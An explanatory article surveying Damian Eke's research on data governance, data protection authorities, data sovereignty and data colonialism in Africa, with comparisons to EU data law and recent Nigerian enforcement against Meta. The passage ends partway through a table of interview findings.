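# Damian Eke on data governance, data sovereignty and data colonialism in Africa

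## Sharing brain data across borders: where Eke's idea of data governance began, to 2021

Data governance is the set of principles, procedures, frameworks and policies that make the handling of data acceptable and responsible, from collection to deletion. In Africa, disputes over data governance include who may use people's health records, phone data and brain scans, and who benefits when a foreign company or university builds something with them. Damian Okaibedi Eke, a philosopher of technology, has published on data governance since the early 2020s. His work bears on the larger claim that African countries need sound data governance before they can have responsible artificial intelligence (AI). He came to the subject through neuroscience, where research groups were already sending brain scans between countries with different laws.

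Eke has a background in philosophy and earned a PhD in computer ethics at De Montfort University in Leicester, where he stayed on as a research fellow. According to his biography from that time on the UNGA76 Science Summit's *Co-convenor* page, he coordinated data governance for the Human Brain Project, the European Union's ten-year programme of brain research and computing. He also chaired the data governance taskforce of the International Brain Initiative, which links the world's large brain projects. He then moved to the University of Nottingham as a transitional assistant professor of computer science. The university's *Damian Eke* page also lists him as chair of the Initiative's working group on data sharing and director of an African Brain Data Science Academy.

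### The basic terms

A weather service practises data governance when it decides who may download its rainfall records, even though the records describe nobody. Data protection is the part of data governance that concerns personal data, such as the name and diagnosis a clinic records for a patient, and the rights of the people the data describe. A data protection authority is the public body that supervises and enforces a country's data protection law. A customer can complain to it if her bank refuses to correct her address. The European Union's data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It entitles a shopper in Madrid to ask an online store for a copy of the data the store holds about her.

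Informed consent means freely agreeing to the use of one's data while knowing what that use involves. A commuter who accepts a bus app's terms, with no way to learn that the company sells her location, has not given informed consent. In *Neuroimaging Data Collection and Sharing*, slides for a workshop in Nigeria on electroencephalography (recording the brain's electrical activity), Eke (2025) distinguishes consent to take part in a study from consent as the legal ground for handling personal data, a distinction that researchers often miss. A volunteer may agree to be scanned while the university relies on the public interest as its legal ground for keeping the images.

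FAIR data are findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable; the acronym has nothing to do with fairness. A bus timetable meets the standard if people can find it and know how to get it, other software can read it, and its licence permits reuse.

Data sovereignty is the claim that a country or community should decide how others use data from its people and territory. A fishing village makes that claim when it insists on a say before a foreign firm analyses its catch records. Data localisation is a narrower idea, a legal duty to store or process data inside the country it comes from. For example, a law might require banks to keep customer records on servers at home. A government can impose localisation without giving the village any say in how others use its records.

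### One dataset, several sets of rules

Eke set out his idea of data governance at length in a paper for the journal *Neuron*, written with twelve co-authors. The paper grew out of the Initiative's working group on data sharing. It appeared online on 15 December 2021 and in print in February 2022.

Eke, Bernard and colleagues (2022), in *International data governance for neuroscience*, start from the problem that brain data cross borders but most of the laws and ethics procedures governing them apply only within particular jurisdictions. No global rule settles conflicts between these laws and procedures, so individual researchers and their institutions bear the risk. An institution that fears liability may then interpret a general law more strictly than necessary and stop sharing data.

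Their best example comes from Finland, where the National Institute for Health and Welfare stopped sharing data in 2019 with the laboratory of Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), because of worries about the GDPR. The two had worked together for decades on type 2 diabetes, using 32,000 DNA samples. They also cite an estimate by European academies that the GDPR affected about 5,000 NIH collaborations in 2019, though "affected" could mean anything from a delayed contract to a cancelled project. The diabetes samples were not brain data, but the Finnish case shows that doubt about what a law requires can be enough to interrupt a long collaboration.

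For Eke and colleagues, data governance covers every principle, procedure, framework and policy that keeps the processing of data "acceptable and responsible" at every stage of the data's life. This includes laws, but also a hospital's internal rules and agreements among the partners in a single project. Part of the idea came from De Montfort, where Fothergill, Knight and colleagues had developed a version for the Human Brain Project in *Responsible Data Governance of Neuroscience Big Data* (2019), which Eke did not co-write. The idea is harder to apply across borders. Within a project, a committee can decide what counts as acceptable, but no equivalent body can decide between Norway and Japan, and the definition leaves open whose judgement should prevail.

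Law is one of six kinds of obstacle in the paper, along with ethics, the meaning of core concepts, language, culture, and the size and complexity of the data. Some of the legal differences are quite basic. The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protects a patient's records for 50 years after death, whereas protection under the GDPR ends when the person dies. The legal grounds for sharing data can also be removed. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an agreement that organisations had used to send personal data from the EU to the United States.

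Researchers also use terms inconsistently. Many treat "anonymisation" and "de-identification" as synonyms, although anonymisation is irreversible and de-identification leaves a way to trace data back to the person. A typical brain imaging protocol yields nearly 50 gigabytes per participant per visit, and researchers in many regions may not be able to afford the infrastructure to store such data. The authors also ask how far a country that funds an archive should subsidise access for everyone else.

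Research on monkeys raises a similar ethical problem. A team can run an experiment in a country that allows it, then send the data to a country that would have forbidden the experiment. This comes close to ethics dumping, which means moving research or technology that would be unacceptable at home to places with weaker rules.

### A scan in three countries

These questions would arise, for example, if a hospital in Lagos scanned a volunteer's brain, an archive in California stored the images, and a company in Berlin later used them to train diagnostic software.

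The volunteer in Lagos has to understand what she is agreeing to, which is harder for later uses of her images. A consent form that mentions only the hospital's own study gives her no say over how her images are used in Berlin. The hospital also needs a lawful basis for handling her data. Under the Nigerian rules that Eke teaches, it must tell her beforehand what kinds of recipient will get the images, how long it will keep them, and that she may complain to the national data protection commission.

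Sending the images to California raises legal questions in both countries. Nigerian rules permit the transfer only if a law, a contract or a comparable instrument gives the data adequate protection on arrival. The archive also sets its own conditions, and Eke and colleagues report a real case of the difficulty these can cause. The Open Data Commons for Spinal Cord Injury, at the University of California, requires all deposits to comply with HIPAA. When a researcher from outside the United States submitted de-identified human data, the curators were unsure whether the data met the American standard, and the researcher had to master a foreign law to find out.

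Even if the Lagos hospital removes the name and blurs the face, the scan is still not anonymous. *Pseudonymisation of neuroimages and data protection* (Eke, Aasebø and colleagues, 2021) explains that brain anatomy varies between people much as fingerprints do. It reviews studies that identified individuals from a small number of anatomical features, and one research group put the possible recognition rate at 99.6 per cent. The risk is limited because a brain can't be photographed in public as a face can. To attach a name to the scan, someone needs another image of the same brain from a source that includes the name.

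This changes the legal position in Berlin. Under HIPAA, de-identified records fall outside the protected category, even if the hospital keeps a code that leads back to the patient. Under the GDPR, data remain personal if anyone could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and technology available. Eke and colleagues conclude that a scan that counts as de-identified in the United States is only pseudonymised in Europe, and so is still personal data. On that reading, the Berlin company has duties that the archive did not have for the same file. It needs its own lawful basis for using the scan, and the volunteer has rights against the company even if she has never heard of it. The company could avoid these duties by fully anonymising the data, for instance by merging many people's scans, but the images would then lose much of their scientific value.

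Consent and a lawful transfer also do not settle who benefits, including whether Lagos receives anything if the software sells. Eke and colleagues list licensing, attribution and commercial exploitation among the matters that governance must cover, and they mention benefit sharing with a reference to the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on genetic resources, but they offer no rule for dividing the gains. A medical benefit is also at stake. If the Berlin team notices a tumour, somebody has to trace the scan back through California to the patient, which is possible only if the hospital kept the code that full anonymisation would have destroyed.

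### What the paper recommends

Eke and colleagues want research teams to deal with such questions before the first scan. They first recommend giving governance priority. Grant applications would include a governance plan, as they already include data management plans, and universities, archives and neurotechnology companies would open data governance offices. They also call for common principles, which researchers, funders, civil society groups and bodies such as UNESCO would work out together across cultures.

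The authors' most concrete proposals are practical tools: short guides to sharing data between particular pairs of countries, help with consent forms, a federated catalogue of brain datasets, and technical and regulatory toolkits. The Lagos hospital could have used a guide for Nigeria and the United States to find out what the California archive would accept. The remaining area is education, where the authors propose university courses, certificates and up-to-date training, especially for neuroscientists in "countries with less economic capacity".

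None of this would be binding. Guidance helps where people do not know what the law permits, as in the Finnish case. It helps much less where laws actually conflict or partners disagree about who should profit. The authors expect good governance to make wider access less risky, but they illustrate the point with a diagram and report no measurements. The work has also been slow. The International Brain Initiative was still developing resources to help researchers through the differing rules, according to *The BRAIN Initiative data-sharing ecosystem*, a 2024 article about the American brain programme and its archives.

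### Where Africa comes in

The main text of the *Neuron* paper never names Africa or an African country. It comes closest in its passages on training for poorer countries, the cost of infrastructure and benefit sharing, and in a remark that European and North American perspectives dominate neuroscience. The paper cites Fothergill and colleagues for that remark, but their observation concerned only English-language writing on the ethics and governance of data. None of the paper's thirteen authors gave an African affiliation, and *The status of MRI databases across the world* lists the Initiative's members as Canada, South Korea, Europe, the United States, Australia, China and Japan.

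The omission weakens the framework as a guide for Africa, because much of it assumes a university that can staff a governance office and a funder that can insist on a plan. In 2022 Eke studied whether five African countries had such institutions. The *Neuron* paper also leans towards openness. Eke and colleagues want to maximise sharing and minimise the risk to researchers and institutions, so they treat borders mostly as obstacles, though a defender of data sovereignty may see a border as the one place where people in Lagos can bargain.

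Eke was already thinking about Africa. The UNGA76 Science Summit biography mentions his work towards a repository that would make African health data "findable and usable", a phrase closer to FAIR data than to data sovereignty. A later project, with Wellcome Trust funding, did include African researchers. Its aim, according to De Montfort University's *DMU expert part of new projects to advance responsible sharing*, was a governance framework for brain and mental health data across four continents. Eke's survey of African brain researchers came later still.

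### The origin of "data colonialism"

Other writers introduced the sharper terms of the African debate, "data extraction" and "data colonialism", before Eke's studies of Africa. Data extraction means taking data from people or places that have little say in how the data are used and get little of the benefit. Data colonialism is the view that such extraction, on a large scale, continues the pattern of historical colonialism.

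Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi (2016), in *Data colonialism through accumulation by dispossession*, proposed "data colonialism" as a metaphor. They argue that one person's photograph of a meal is worth almost nothing as data, but a firm that links millions of such traces owns a valuable commodity, and that users have given up control of it through licence agreements. Couldry and Mejias, in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), developed the metaphor into a thesis that companies appropriate human life through data, as colonial powers once appropriated territory. In a later survey of the field, *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), they compare this with the seizure of land that began historical colonialism. They mean the thesis to cover people in rich countries too.

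Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, made the case about Africa specifically. One of her examples is Facebook's 2016 announcement that it would map the population density of most of the continent from satellite images and population data. In her view, the company gave itself authority over what counts as knowledge of Africa's people. She also objects to talk of "mining" a "data rich continent", because it hides the individuals behind the data and the question of their consent. She criticizes the business model of the large technology companies but does not reject AI as such, and she thinks good data on gender inequality in Ethiopia, for example, would be invaluable.

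Some scholars who share much of this outlook criticise the term. Couldry and Mejias report that Antonio Casilli, who studies digital labour, objects to loose use of "colonialism" because it lumps together every unequal relation between countries and casts formerly colonised ones as mere victims. If Casilli is right and the hospital in Lagos could have refused the transfer or set its own terms, "colonial" is a poor description of the exchange, even if most of the money ends up in Berlin.

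## Data institutions in five African countries: the 2022 study and what has changed since

In July 2022 Eke and seven co-authors published a study of Nigeria's national identity programme, which aimed to store the fingerprints, iris scans and facial images of more than 100 million people in one government database. Everyone who enrols receives a National Identification Number, which the government proposed to link to pensions, health care, tax and voting. Nigeria had no data protection act at the time.

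In *Nigeria's Digital Identification (ID) Management Program*, Eke, Oloyede and colleagues (2022) describe events that gave Nigerians reason to be wary. In 2001 the government hired a French company, Sagem, to produce 70 million identity cards. The project ended in a bribery scandal, and it is still unclear what happened to the personal data Sagem collected. In August 2020 the National Identity Management Commission released a phone app that showed the details of random citizens, and withdrew it two days later.

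For the study, Eke and colleagues first asked 38 experts in law, policy, technology and data ethics what might go wrong, and 20 replied. They used the replies to draw up ten possible concerns for an online questionnaire, which 305 people answered. Of the 274 respondents who had enrolled in the programme, 182 (66.4 per cent) did not trust the government to use their data responsibly. The most common concern was privacy and security (75.6 per cent), ahead of human rights abuses (54.9 per cent) and discrimination or exclusion (54.5 per cent). Lack of informed consent came ninth, at 38.5 per cent.

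The percentages for the ten concerns all fit a base of 213 of the 305 respondents: the 182 who distrusted the government and the 31 who had not enrolled. The 92 who trusted the government were apparently not shown the list of concerns. If none of them worried about privacy, the share of all respondents who did would be about 53 per cent. The survey was entirely online, and more than a third of respondents had postgraduate education. Eke and colleagues think the mix of men and women and of education levels makes the results easier to generalise, but the survey missed Nigerians without internet access, who may find enrolment hardest.

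On consent, they argue that people must hand over their data without learning precisely who will see the data or why. Better consent forms would not solve this. According to ThisDay's *Ethical Problems in AI and Digital Legislation in Nigeria (Part 2)* (2025), Nigerians now need the number for things such as opening a bank account and getting a SIM card, so few people can freely refuse it. A state can base compulsory registration on a statute instead of consent, but it still owes people an explanation and limits on how their data are used. Several of the paper's recommendations would help provide these, including disclosing what each private company does in the system, decentralising data storage, and legal guarantees against intrusive surveillance.

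The cultural part of the study is less developed. Eke and colleagues want a system that respects "unique Nigerian values" but name none, and they acknowledge that the survey did not compare people by ethnicity, religion, income or politics. Their most concrete social concern is exclusion. Fingerprints fade with age, and people with a rare genetic condition have none, so a pensioner whose fingerprints the scanner cannot read could lose her pension.

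### The five-country study

The eight researchers who wrote the identity paper then worked with two others on a wider study for the Centre for the Study of the Economies of Africa (CSEA), a Nigerian think tank. In *Responsible Data Governance in Africa*, Eke, Ochang and colleagues (2022) asked which institutions were missing in Nigeria, Morocco, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa, and what the existing ones lacked. They combined desk research, focus groups and an analysis of laws and regulations.

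The researchers looked for five kinds of institution. Parliaments and ministries make rules about data, and data protection authorities and civil society groups enforce them. Universities and think tanks supply research. Banks, hospitals and government departments apply the rules to the data they hold. Repositories and computing centres make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable (FAIR).

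Eke and colleagues then examined the data protection authorities under three headings. "People" covered the staff's mix of skills and whether the authority's culture reflected African values. "Processes" covered open policymaking, enforcement plans and risk assessment. "Technology" included funding for the technology. The table gives their findings on the five authorities as of 2022.

| Country | Main rules on personal data | Authority | Independence | Resources |
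|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2019 regulation, no act | An information technology agency, then a new Data Protection Bureau from February 2022 | Agency under a ministry; bureau's status uncertain | Too little money for enough skilled staff |
| Morocco | 2009 law | National data protection commission | "Debatable" | No funding figures found |
| Kenya | 2019 act | Office of the Data Protection Commissioner | Must consult a minister on its internal structure | Budget from parliament; commissioner wanted more |
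| Mauritius | 2017 act | Data Protection Office | Called independent, but also placed under a ministry | 5.5 million rupees; short of staff |
| South Africa | 2013 act | Information Regulator | Subject only to the constitution and the law | Too little money to carry out its full mandate |

All five countries had rules on personal data, but Eke and colleagues found no law in any of them that covered data as a whole. In four of the countries, a ministry's crop or traffic records therefore had no general rules on quality, access or reuse. The gap was smaller in Mauritius, where they reported an open data policy dating from 2016 and a data-sharing policy.

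Their main concern is the authorities' dependence on government. An authority that answers to a ministry may have to investigate that ministry's own databases, and they note that the Nigerian government collects more personal data than most large corporations in the country. Legal independence alone does not make an authority effective. South Africa's regulator was independent, but it reported in 2019/20 that it lacked the money to do its whole job.

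The laws and authorities referred to autonomy, justice, transparency and accountability, but none mentioned values that Eke and colleagues consider distinctively African, such as solidarity and interconnectedness. *Shaping Responsible Data Governance Institutions in Africa*, a policy brief from the previous month (Eke 2022), adds communitarianism and social justice to the missing values. Neither publication shows how a law built on solidarity would differ in practice, so a legislator could put "solidarity" in a preamble and leave the rest of the law unchanged. A law built on solidarity might, for example, let a fishing village decide together about its catch records, or require a company to share its profits with the people whose data it used.

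### How far the evidence goes

The CSEA report contains few hard numbers. The Mauritian office had issued 70 decisions, and the Kenyan office had held 16 awareness and consultation forums since 2020. South Africa had around 55 data centres and 54 per cent of the continent's data centre floor space, though floor space is a poor guide to whether anyone outside can find or reuse the data.

The most favourable figures come from Nigeria, where 74 per cent of respondents to a July 2020 survey thought the data protection regulation met the country's needs. The regulator ran the survey itself, and Eke and colleagues do not give the number of respondents. Nigeria was also the only country where they found any evaluation of an authority's work, although its regulator was among the least independent.

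The researchers do not report how many focus groups they held or how many people took part. Representatives of the authorities agreed that they had too little funding but would not discuss it in detail. Language problems kept the researchers from finding any funding information for Morocco. They found no institution doing research on data governance in Morocco or Mauritius, but concede that one might exist without being visible online. For Morocco in particular, the language problems make their search weak evidence that no such institution existed.

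The study also cannot measure conditions across the continent, because four of its five countries already had a data protection statute and none is in Central Africa. Countries without any law or authority probably had larger gaps.

### A continental law and its European model

Eke and colleagues recommend making data protection authorities independent and funding them properly. They want companies to create data governance posts and build repositories, universities to teach data ethics, and citizens to learn their rights. Their most ambitious proposal is a law covering all kinds of data, preferably for all of Africa, so that data can move without "jurisdictional constraints". They ask governments to give up "protectionist" national systems, which in their view hurt people and businesses.

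The brief and the full report give different reasons for such a law. In the brief, Eke emphasises power, arguing that no African rules deal with large technology companies' monopolisation of data or governments' disproportionate access to it, and that a new law should distribute the benefits fairly. The full report puts more weight on reuse, innovation and competitiveness. These aims can conflict. For example, a rule that opens African health data to everyone may help a well-equipped foreign company more than a clinic in Mombasa.

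Eke and colleagues praise the European Union for leading on data governance law and take their definition of data from a proposed EU act. But they also warn that Mauritius may have neglected its own culture by aligning its 2017 act closely with the GDPR and a Council of Europe convention. These positions are compatible if African countries can borrow Europe's institutions and replace the values behind them, but they do not explain how to separate the institutions from the values.

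Copying Europe's approach to data protection had not brought every expected benefit either. The law firm Gide wrote around 2024 that the European Commission did not recognise any African country's data protection as adequate. Such recognition makes data transfers from the EU easier. The pressure to follow foreign models continues, and in *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* (November 2026), Okolo, Abiero and Musoni trace how EU law and competition between the United States and China influence African rules.

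### The dispute over data sovereignty and localisation

Eke and colleagues do not name any national system they consider protectionist or give evidence of the harm such systems do. Their objection would presumably cover strict data localisation, but there is a serious case for localisation, because a government that cannot control where its tax records or medical files go has little to bargain with when a foreign company wants them. ThisDay's *Ethical Problems in AI and Digital Legislation in Nigeria (Part 3)* (2025) treats data as a national asset and Nigeria's 2023 act as a legal basis for national control over it. Hogan Lovells' *Overview of data protection laws in Africa* describes continental talks on localisation, prompted by the storage of sensitive material on servers outside Africa.

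Localisation can also deepen the dependence on foreign companies that it is supposed to end. More than half of Africa's data centre space is in South Africa, so many governments would have to build their own facilities or pay someone else to do so. If a foreign cloud company builds and runs the local data centre, the data stays in the country, but the country still relies on that company for equipment, software and repairs.

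Governments may also gain more from localisation than citizens do. Records on local servers are easier for local police and security services to reach, and the Nigerian identity study shows how little some citizens trust the state with their data. In IAPP's *Evaluating African nations' comprehensive privacy laws and their implementation*, Bridget Andere of the digital rights group Access Now says the main weaknesses in African data protection are that the laws contain too many exemptions and the authorities lack independence. Where both weaknesses are present, a localisation law may protect people from a foreign company but leave them exposed to their own government.

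Togo already requires permission for data transfers outside the West African bloc ECOWAS. Its data protection authority also wants sensitive government data to stay in Togo or in another trusted African country, according to allAfrica's *Vos données personnelles sont-elles protégées ?* (2026). This fits the idea of a shared African data space better than strict national localisation does, but it depends on investment in a cloud service that works across borders.

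### What changed by 2026

The report by Eke and colleagues does not mention the African Union's Data Policy Framework, which the Union endorsed in February 2022, seven months before the report appeared. The framework covers both personal and non-personal data and supports the movement of data between African countries. It offers guidance to governments but is not the binding law that Eke and colleagues wanted.

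More countries now have laws on personal data. In April 2026, CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa*, a dashboard from Strathmore University in Nairobi, showed 44 countries with such laws and 37 with working data protection authorities. The payments company Yellow Card counted 45 and 39, according to WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026). The newest laws are those of Djibouti, the Gambia and Burundi. They date from between June 2025 and January 2026, according to Tech Economy's *Paradigm Initiative calls out African countries yet to enact data protection laws*.

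Nigeria's 2023 Data Protection Act created the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, an independent regulator that can investigate and impose sanctions. It replaced a bureau that had been set up by executive decision. By August 2026 the government had also ordered every federal ministry, department and agency to appoint a data protection officer (Diarra, *Nigeria Forces Every Government Agency to Appoint a Data Protection Officer*, 2026). This partly meets Eke and colleagues' call for data governance posts, but the officers cover only personal data.

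Funding and independence remain concerns elsewhere. In September 2026 the chair of the Senegalese parliament's law committee called for more resources for African authorities, according to allAfrica's *Un parlementaire sénégalais plaide pour le renforcement des moyens des autorités* (2026). Kenya's president still nominates the data commissioner. The Rio Times' *Kenya Nominates New Data Privacy Chief* (2026) reported in November that William Ruto had chosen Lydia Chelagat, whose nomination needs parliament's approval.

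Enforcement has become more visible. WeeTracker reports that a Ugandan court jailed a director of a digital lender in July 2025 for using personal data without consent, the country's first criminal conviction of this kind. It also reports that Nigeria's data protection commission fined the broadcaster MultiChoice about $500,000. Nigeria's dealings with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, were a harder test of enforcement.

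### Nigeria against Meta

In February 2025, after a 17-month investigation, the Nigerian commission found that Meta had not obtained proper consent for advertising based on users' behaviour. It ordered Meta to obtain that consent, to stop sending Nigerians' data abroad without approval, to stop collecting data about people who did not use its services, and to pay $32.8 million. Meta challenged the orders in court and threatened to close its operations in Nigeria.

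The two sides settled that October. allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), an investigation by the newspaper Premium Times, reports that the commission withdrew the fine and all its specific orders. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, promised its "best endeavours" to improve its data protection measures, and agreed to pay the commission's lawyers. The commission kept its power to act on future breaches. Its spokesman said it preferred correcting problems to relying on fines, but a data protection lawyer told the newspaper that the act already required most of what Meta had promised.

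The lawyer Olumide Babalola argues that the settlement weakened Nigeria's data sovereignty, by which he means that data generated in Nigeria stay subject to Nigerian law and oversight. On this view, a regulator's ability to enforce its orders matters more than whether data are stored in Nigeria. Babalola is not neutral, since he is a trustee of the Laws and Rights Awareness Initiative, which took Meta to court, and he represented the group in that case. Eke and colleagues had cited the group's earlier case against Zoom as an example of civil society holding companies to account.

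The group won in September 2026. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a Lagos judge held that Meta could not use its terms of service to justify advertising profiles and had transferred data abroad unlawfully. The court gave Meta eight weeks to show that its Nigerian operations complied with the act. The damages were one thousandth of the general damages claimed, and Meta can appeal.

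Private lawsuits are an unreliable substitute for a strong regulator. A court in Delta State rejected another privacy claim against Meta, for $25 million, because the applicant had not produced enough evidence (Agbo, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*, 2026). A regulator can spend 17 months investigating how a company handles personal data, which individuals can rarely find out for themselves.

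Nigeria's consumer protection commission has been tougher so far. It imposed a separate $220 million penalty on Meta and WhatsApp for breaching consumer and privacy law, the law firm Templars reported. Meta lost its first appeal and was negotiating a settlement of that case too in September 2026, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

The data protection settlement also complicates Eke and colleagues' advice on funding, which includes partnerships with private companies. In June 2026 the commission launched a two-year programme of training, research and public awareness with Meta's support, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). The commission insists that its powers are unaffected. But an authority that relies on a company for part of its work, like one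 that relies on a ministry, has a reason to avoid conflict with it.

Meta's threat to leave Nigeria supports the case for countries acting together, because a company can more easily abandon one country than a whole region whose authorities enforce the same rules. In February 2026, members of the Southern African Development Community discussed forming a bloc of data protection authorities, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly update on privacy in Africa January February 2026* (2026), but the plan concerned their joint role in international meetings, not joint enforcement.

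## The ethics inside European data law: the study with Bernd Stahl, 2024

In March 2024, Eke and Bernd Stahl, a professor at Nottingham who works on the ethics of technology, published *Ethics in the Governance of Data and Digital Technology*, which examines eight EU laws and policies to find the ethical positions behind them. The study is not about Africa, but it helps an African government that wants to borrow Europe's data laws without the values behind them, because the government first has to know what those values are.

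Eke and Stahl start from the law and work back to the ethics behind it, which the technical language of regulation often hides. Research on the ethics of technology usually moves the other way, from a possible harm to a proposed rule. Privacy law developed in roughly that order. Two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, argued for a right to privacy in 1890. The threat from computers became clear only in the second half of the twentieth century, when reformers drew up principles for handling information fairly and legislators turned them into law. Eke and Stahl chose the EU because it presents itself as a union of values, and its treaty lists dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity among them.

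### Eight documents and five headings

Eke and Stahl started from a list of EU data initiatives compiled by the International Association of Privacy Professionals and also followed public debate. They chose six laws and two strategies without legal force.

| Document | Subject | Example of what Eke and Stahl found |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data | Rights to see, correct and erase one's data |
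| ePrivacy Directive | Electronic communications, including cookies | Confidentiality of communications |
| Data Governance Act | Reuse of protected public data; data-sharing services | "Data altruism" |
| Data Act | Data from connected devices; contracts about data | A test for unfair contract terms |
| Digital Markets Act | Powerful "gatekeeper" platforms | Unequal bargaining power |
| Digital Services Act | Illegal content and other online risks | Risk assessments by the largest platforms |
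| Strategy for Data | Plan for a European data economy | Shared data spaces for health, energy and other fields |
| Cybersecurity Strategy | Defence against attacks and breaches | A network of security centres |

Eke and Stahl analysed the texts in NVivo, a program for labelling and sorting passages. They used five headings: ethical concerns, justifications for the rules, principles, implementation and recommendations. They drew narrower labels, such as "consent" under principles, from the texts themselves. Eke did all the labelling, and Stahl reviewed it.

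Eke and Stahl found 13 concerns, 24 principles and 15 means of implementation. The concerns include data breaches, discrimination and governments' disproportionate access to data. One principle is opposition to dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into a choice. For example, a shopping site might show "accept all" on a large green button and hide the option to refuse three menus down. They connect this principle to autonomy, because people tricked into agreeing have not really consented.

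Another principle is data altruism, which means voluntarily making data available for the common good. Eke and Stahl's example is OpenSchufa, a project in which people shared their credit scores so that others could look for discrimination in the scoring system. The Data Governance Act supports data altruism with a common European consent form and a register of organisations that collect the data.

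The unfairness test, one of the means of implementation, covers contracts between companies. For example, if a tractor manufacturer imposes a clause that denies a small repair firm any use of the machines' data, and the clause fails the test, the firm need not obey it. The draft Data Act that Eke and Stahl describe protected only small and medium-sized firms, but the adopted version protects companies of any size. Eke and Stahl are more doubtful about smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, and ask who would be responsible for a mistake.

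The totals depend on how finely Eke divided the labels. "Agency", "autonomy" and "consent" count as three principles, although the paper explains each using the others. "Security" is listed as both a concern and a principle. The lists also do not show how often a principle occurs or how much weight it carries.

### Individual rights and signs of a communal ethic

Eke and Stahl conclude that the EU's rules express their ethics mainly as human rights and mostly protect individual citizens and consumers. They treat human rights as narrower than ethics. People dispute much of ethics, but a human rights document records a temporary agreement, enforceable in court, about which moral claims everyone can make. This allows a parliament to protect privacy, for example, without first agreeing on why it matters.

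For the same reason, the rules fit several ethical theories. A follower of Kant can condemn identity theft because it violates duties owed to persons, and a utilitarian can condemn it because of its consequences. Eke and Stahl compare this with medical ethics, where doctors can agree on principles such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy while philosophers still argue about the foundations. But most consumer protection law would also fit both theories, so this finding adds little that is specific to data.

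Eke and Stahl also suggest, more originally, that a communal ethic may be gaining influence. They point to data cooperatives, whose members pool their data and decide together how to use them, and to the common data spaces planned for whole sectors such as health and farming. Both respond to the worry that a few large companies, mostly American, take most of the value from data. Eke and Stahl expect that, if this reading is right, future laws will put more emphasis on solidarity. They hope for attention to working conditions and collective bargaining, which EU data policy had largely ignored. Solidarity is also one of the "African" values that Eke had found missing from African data laws, so the two continents' stated values may differ less than his earlier work suggests.

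Economic policy could explain the same measures. The Strategy for Data promotes data spaces partly to keep the EU "at the forefront of the data-agile economy", and farmers might join a data cooperative just to get a better price. Eke and Stahl accept that an ethic centred on the individual could justify these policies too.

### Medical data: privacy against openness

The paper's main criticism of the EU's rules is that they promote many principles without explaining what to do when these conflict. Eke and Stahl give the example of medical research data, where data protection can clash with openness, transparency and the FAIR standard.

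Suppose a hospital in Lyon has brain scans and records from 400 people with a rare form of epilepsy. If it publishes everything, other researchers can check its results and look for new treatments. But a patient's age, town and diagnosis might be enough for a neighbour to recognise her. If the hospital deleted the ages and towns, researchers studying how the disease develops would lose the information they need most.

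The GDPR sometimes allows limits on a right if they are necessary and proportionate and no reasonable alternative exists. In Lyon, an alternative might be to let approved researchers study the scans on the hospital's own computers. This would be enough to check a published result, but perhaps not to combine scans from fifty hospitals. Two careful committees could therefore reach different decisions. Eke and Stahl say it remains unclear what "necessary" and "proportional" mean for new kinds of research data.

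Privacy conflicts less with FAIR data than Eke and Stahl suggest, because data can be FAIR without being open. A hospital, for example, could publish a description of its scans and the conditions for access without making the scans public. Full openness is much harder to reconcile with privacy.

Eke and Stahl also overstate the problem when they write that EU data governance has no mechanism for relating such values to one another. Ethics committees, data protection authorities and courts already settle conflicts between them case by case, though a hospital may struggle to predict their decisions. The EU has since adopted a law on health data, the European Health Data Space regulation, which has been in force since March 2025. Under it, public bodies will decide who may reuse health records for research, and patients will be able to opt out. Most of its rules on reuse apply only from 2029.

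Eke and Stahl think philosophical ethics could help weigh the values. But ethical theories that agree about identity theft may disagree about the Lyon case. A Kantian might treat one patient's refusal as decisive, whereas a utilitarian might count the future patients her scan could help. Stahl later looked to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory concerns how people reach agreement through discussion. In *The Ethics of Data and Its Governance*, Stahl (2025) uses brain data to argue that data influence what people believe to be real, and so what they consider ethical. He wants ethics to be more central to data governance.

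### Limits of the study

One person coded the texts, and another reader might have divided them differently. Eke and Stahl report no measure of agreement between coders. Other researchers can check the work using a public dataset with the same title, *Ethics in the Governance of Data and Digital Technology* (2024), which contains the coding tree and the document analysis.

A more serious problem is that researchers who look for ethics in a document tend to find it. The Strategy for Data, for example, links trust to strict data protection on the grounds that citizens will otherwise not embrace data-driven innovations. This argument may be ethical or commercial, but the coding scheme has no separate heading for commercial motives. Eke and Stahl acknowledge that they took the documents as given, and they call for research into who drafted them and whose interests prevailed. They also note that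 their analysis cannot show whether anyone follows the principles in practice.

The eight documents do not include the AI Act, though the Commission had proposed it in 2021 and Eke and Stahl give the use of data for AI as one reason for the study. Because the Act contains rules on training data, the study leaves out an important part of EU data governance. The study also covers only the EU. Eke and Stahl recommend comparisons with other legal systems and name the United States and China, but no African country.

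### What brain researchers said in six regions

For *Perceptions on the Ethical and Legal Principles that Influence Global Brain Data*, Ochang, Eke and Stahl (2024) interviewed 21 neuroscientists about the ethical and legal issues that arise in brain research. Paschal Ochang had also worked on the five-country African report. The interviews provide some evidence about practice and about other continents. The team recruited participants through the International Brain Initiative, the LATBrain Initiative in Latin America and the Society of Neuroscientists of Africa, so the study included African researchers, whom Eke's 2022 *Neuron* paper had lacked.

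The interviews took place on Zoom and lasted 15 to 20 minutes each. The team matched the answers to principles from an earlier literature review and counted how often each principle came up.

| Region | Interviewees | Principles discussed most | A concern from the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | Fairness and transparency, proportionality, legal basis, privacy | Slow and costly ethics approval |
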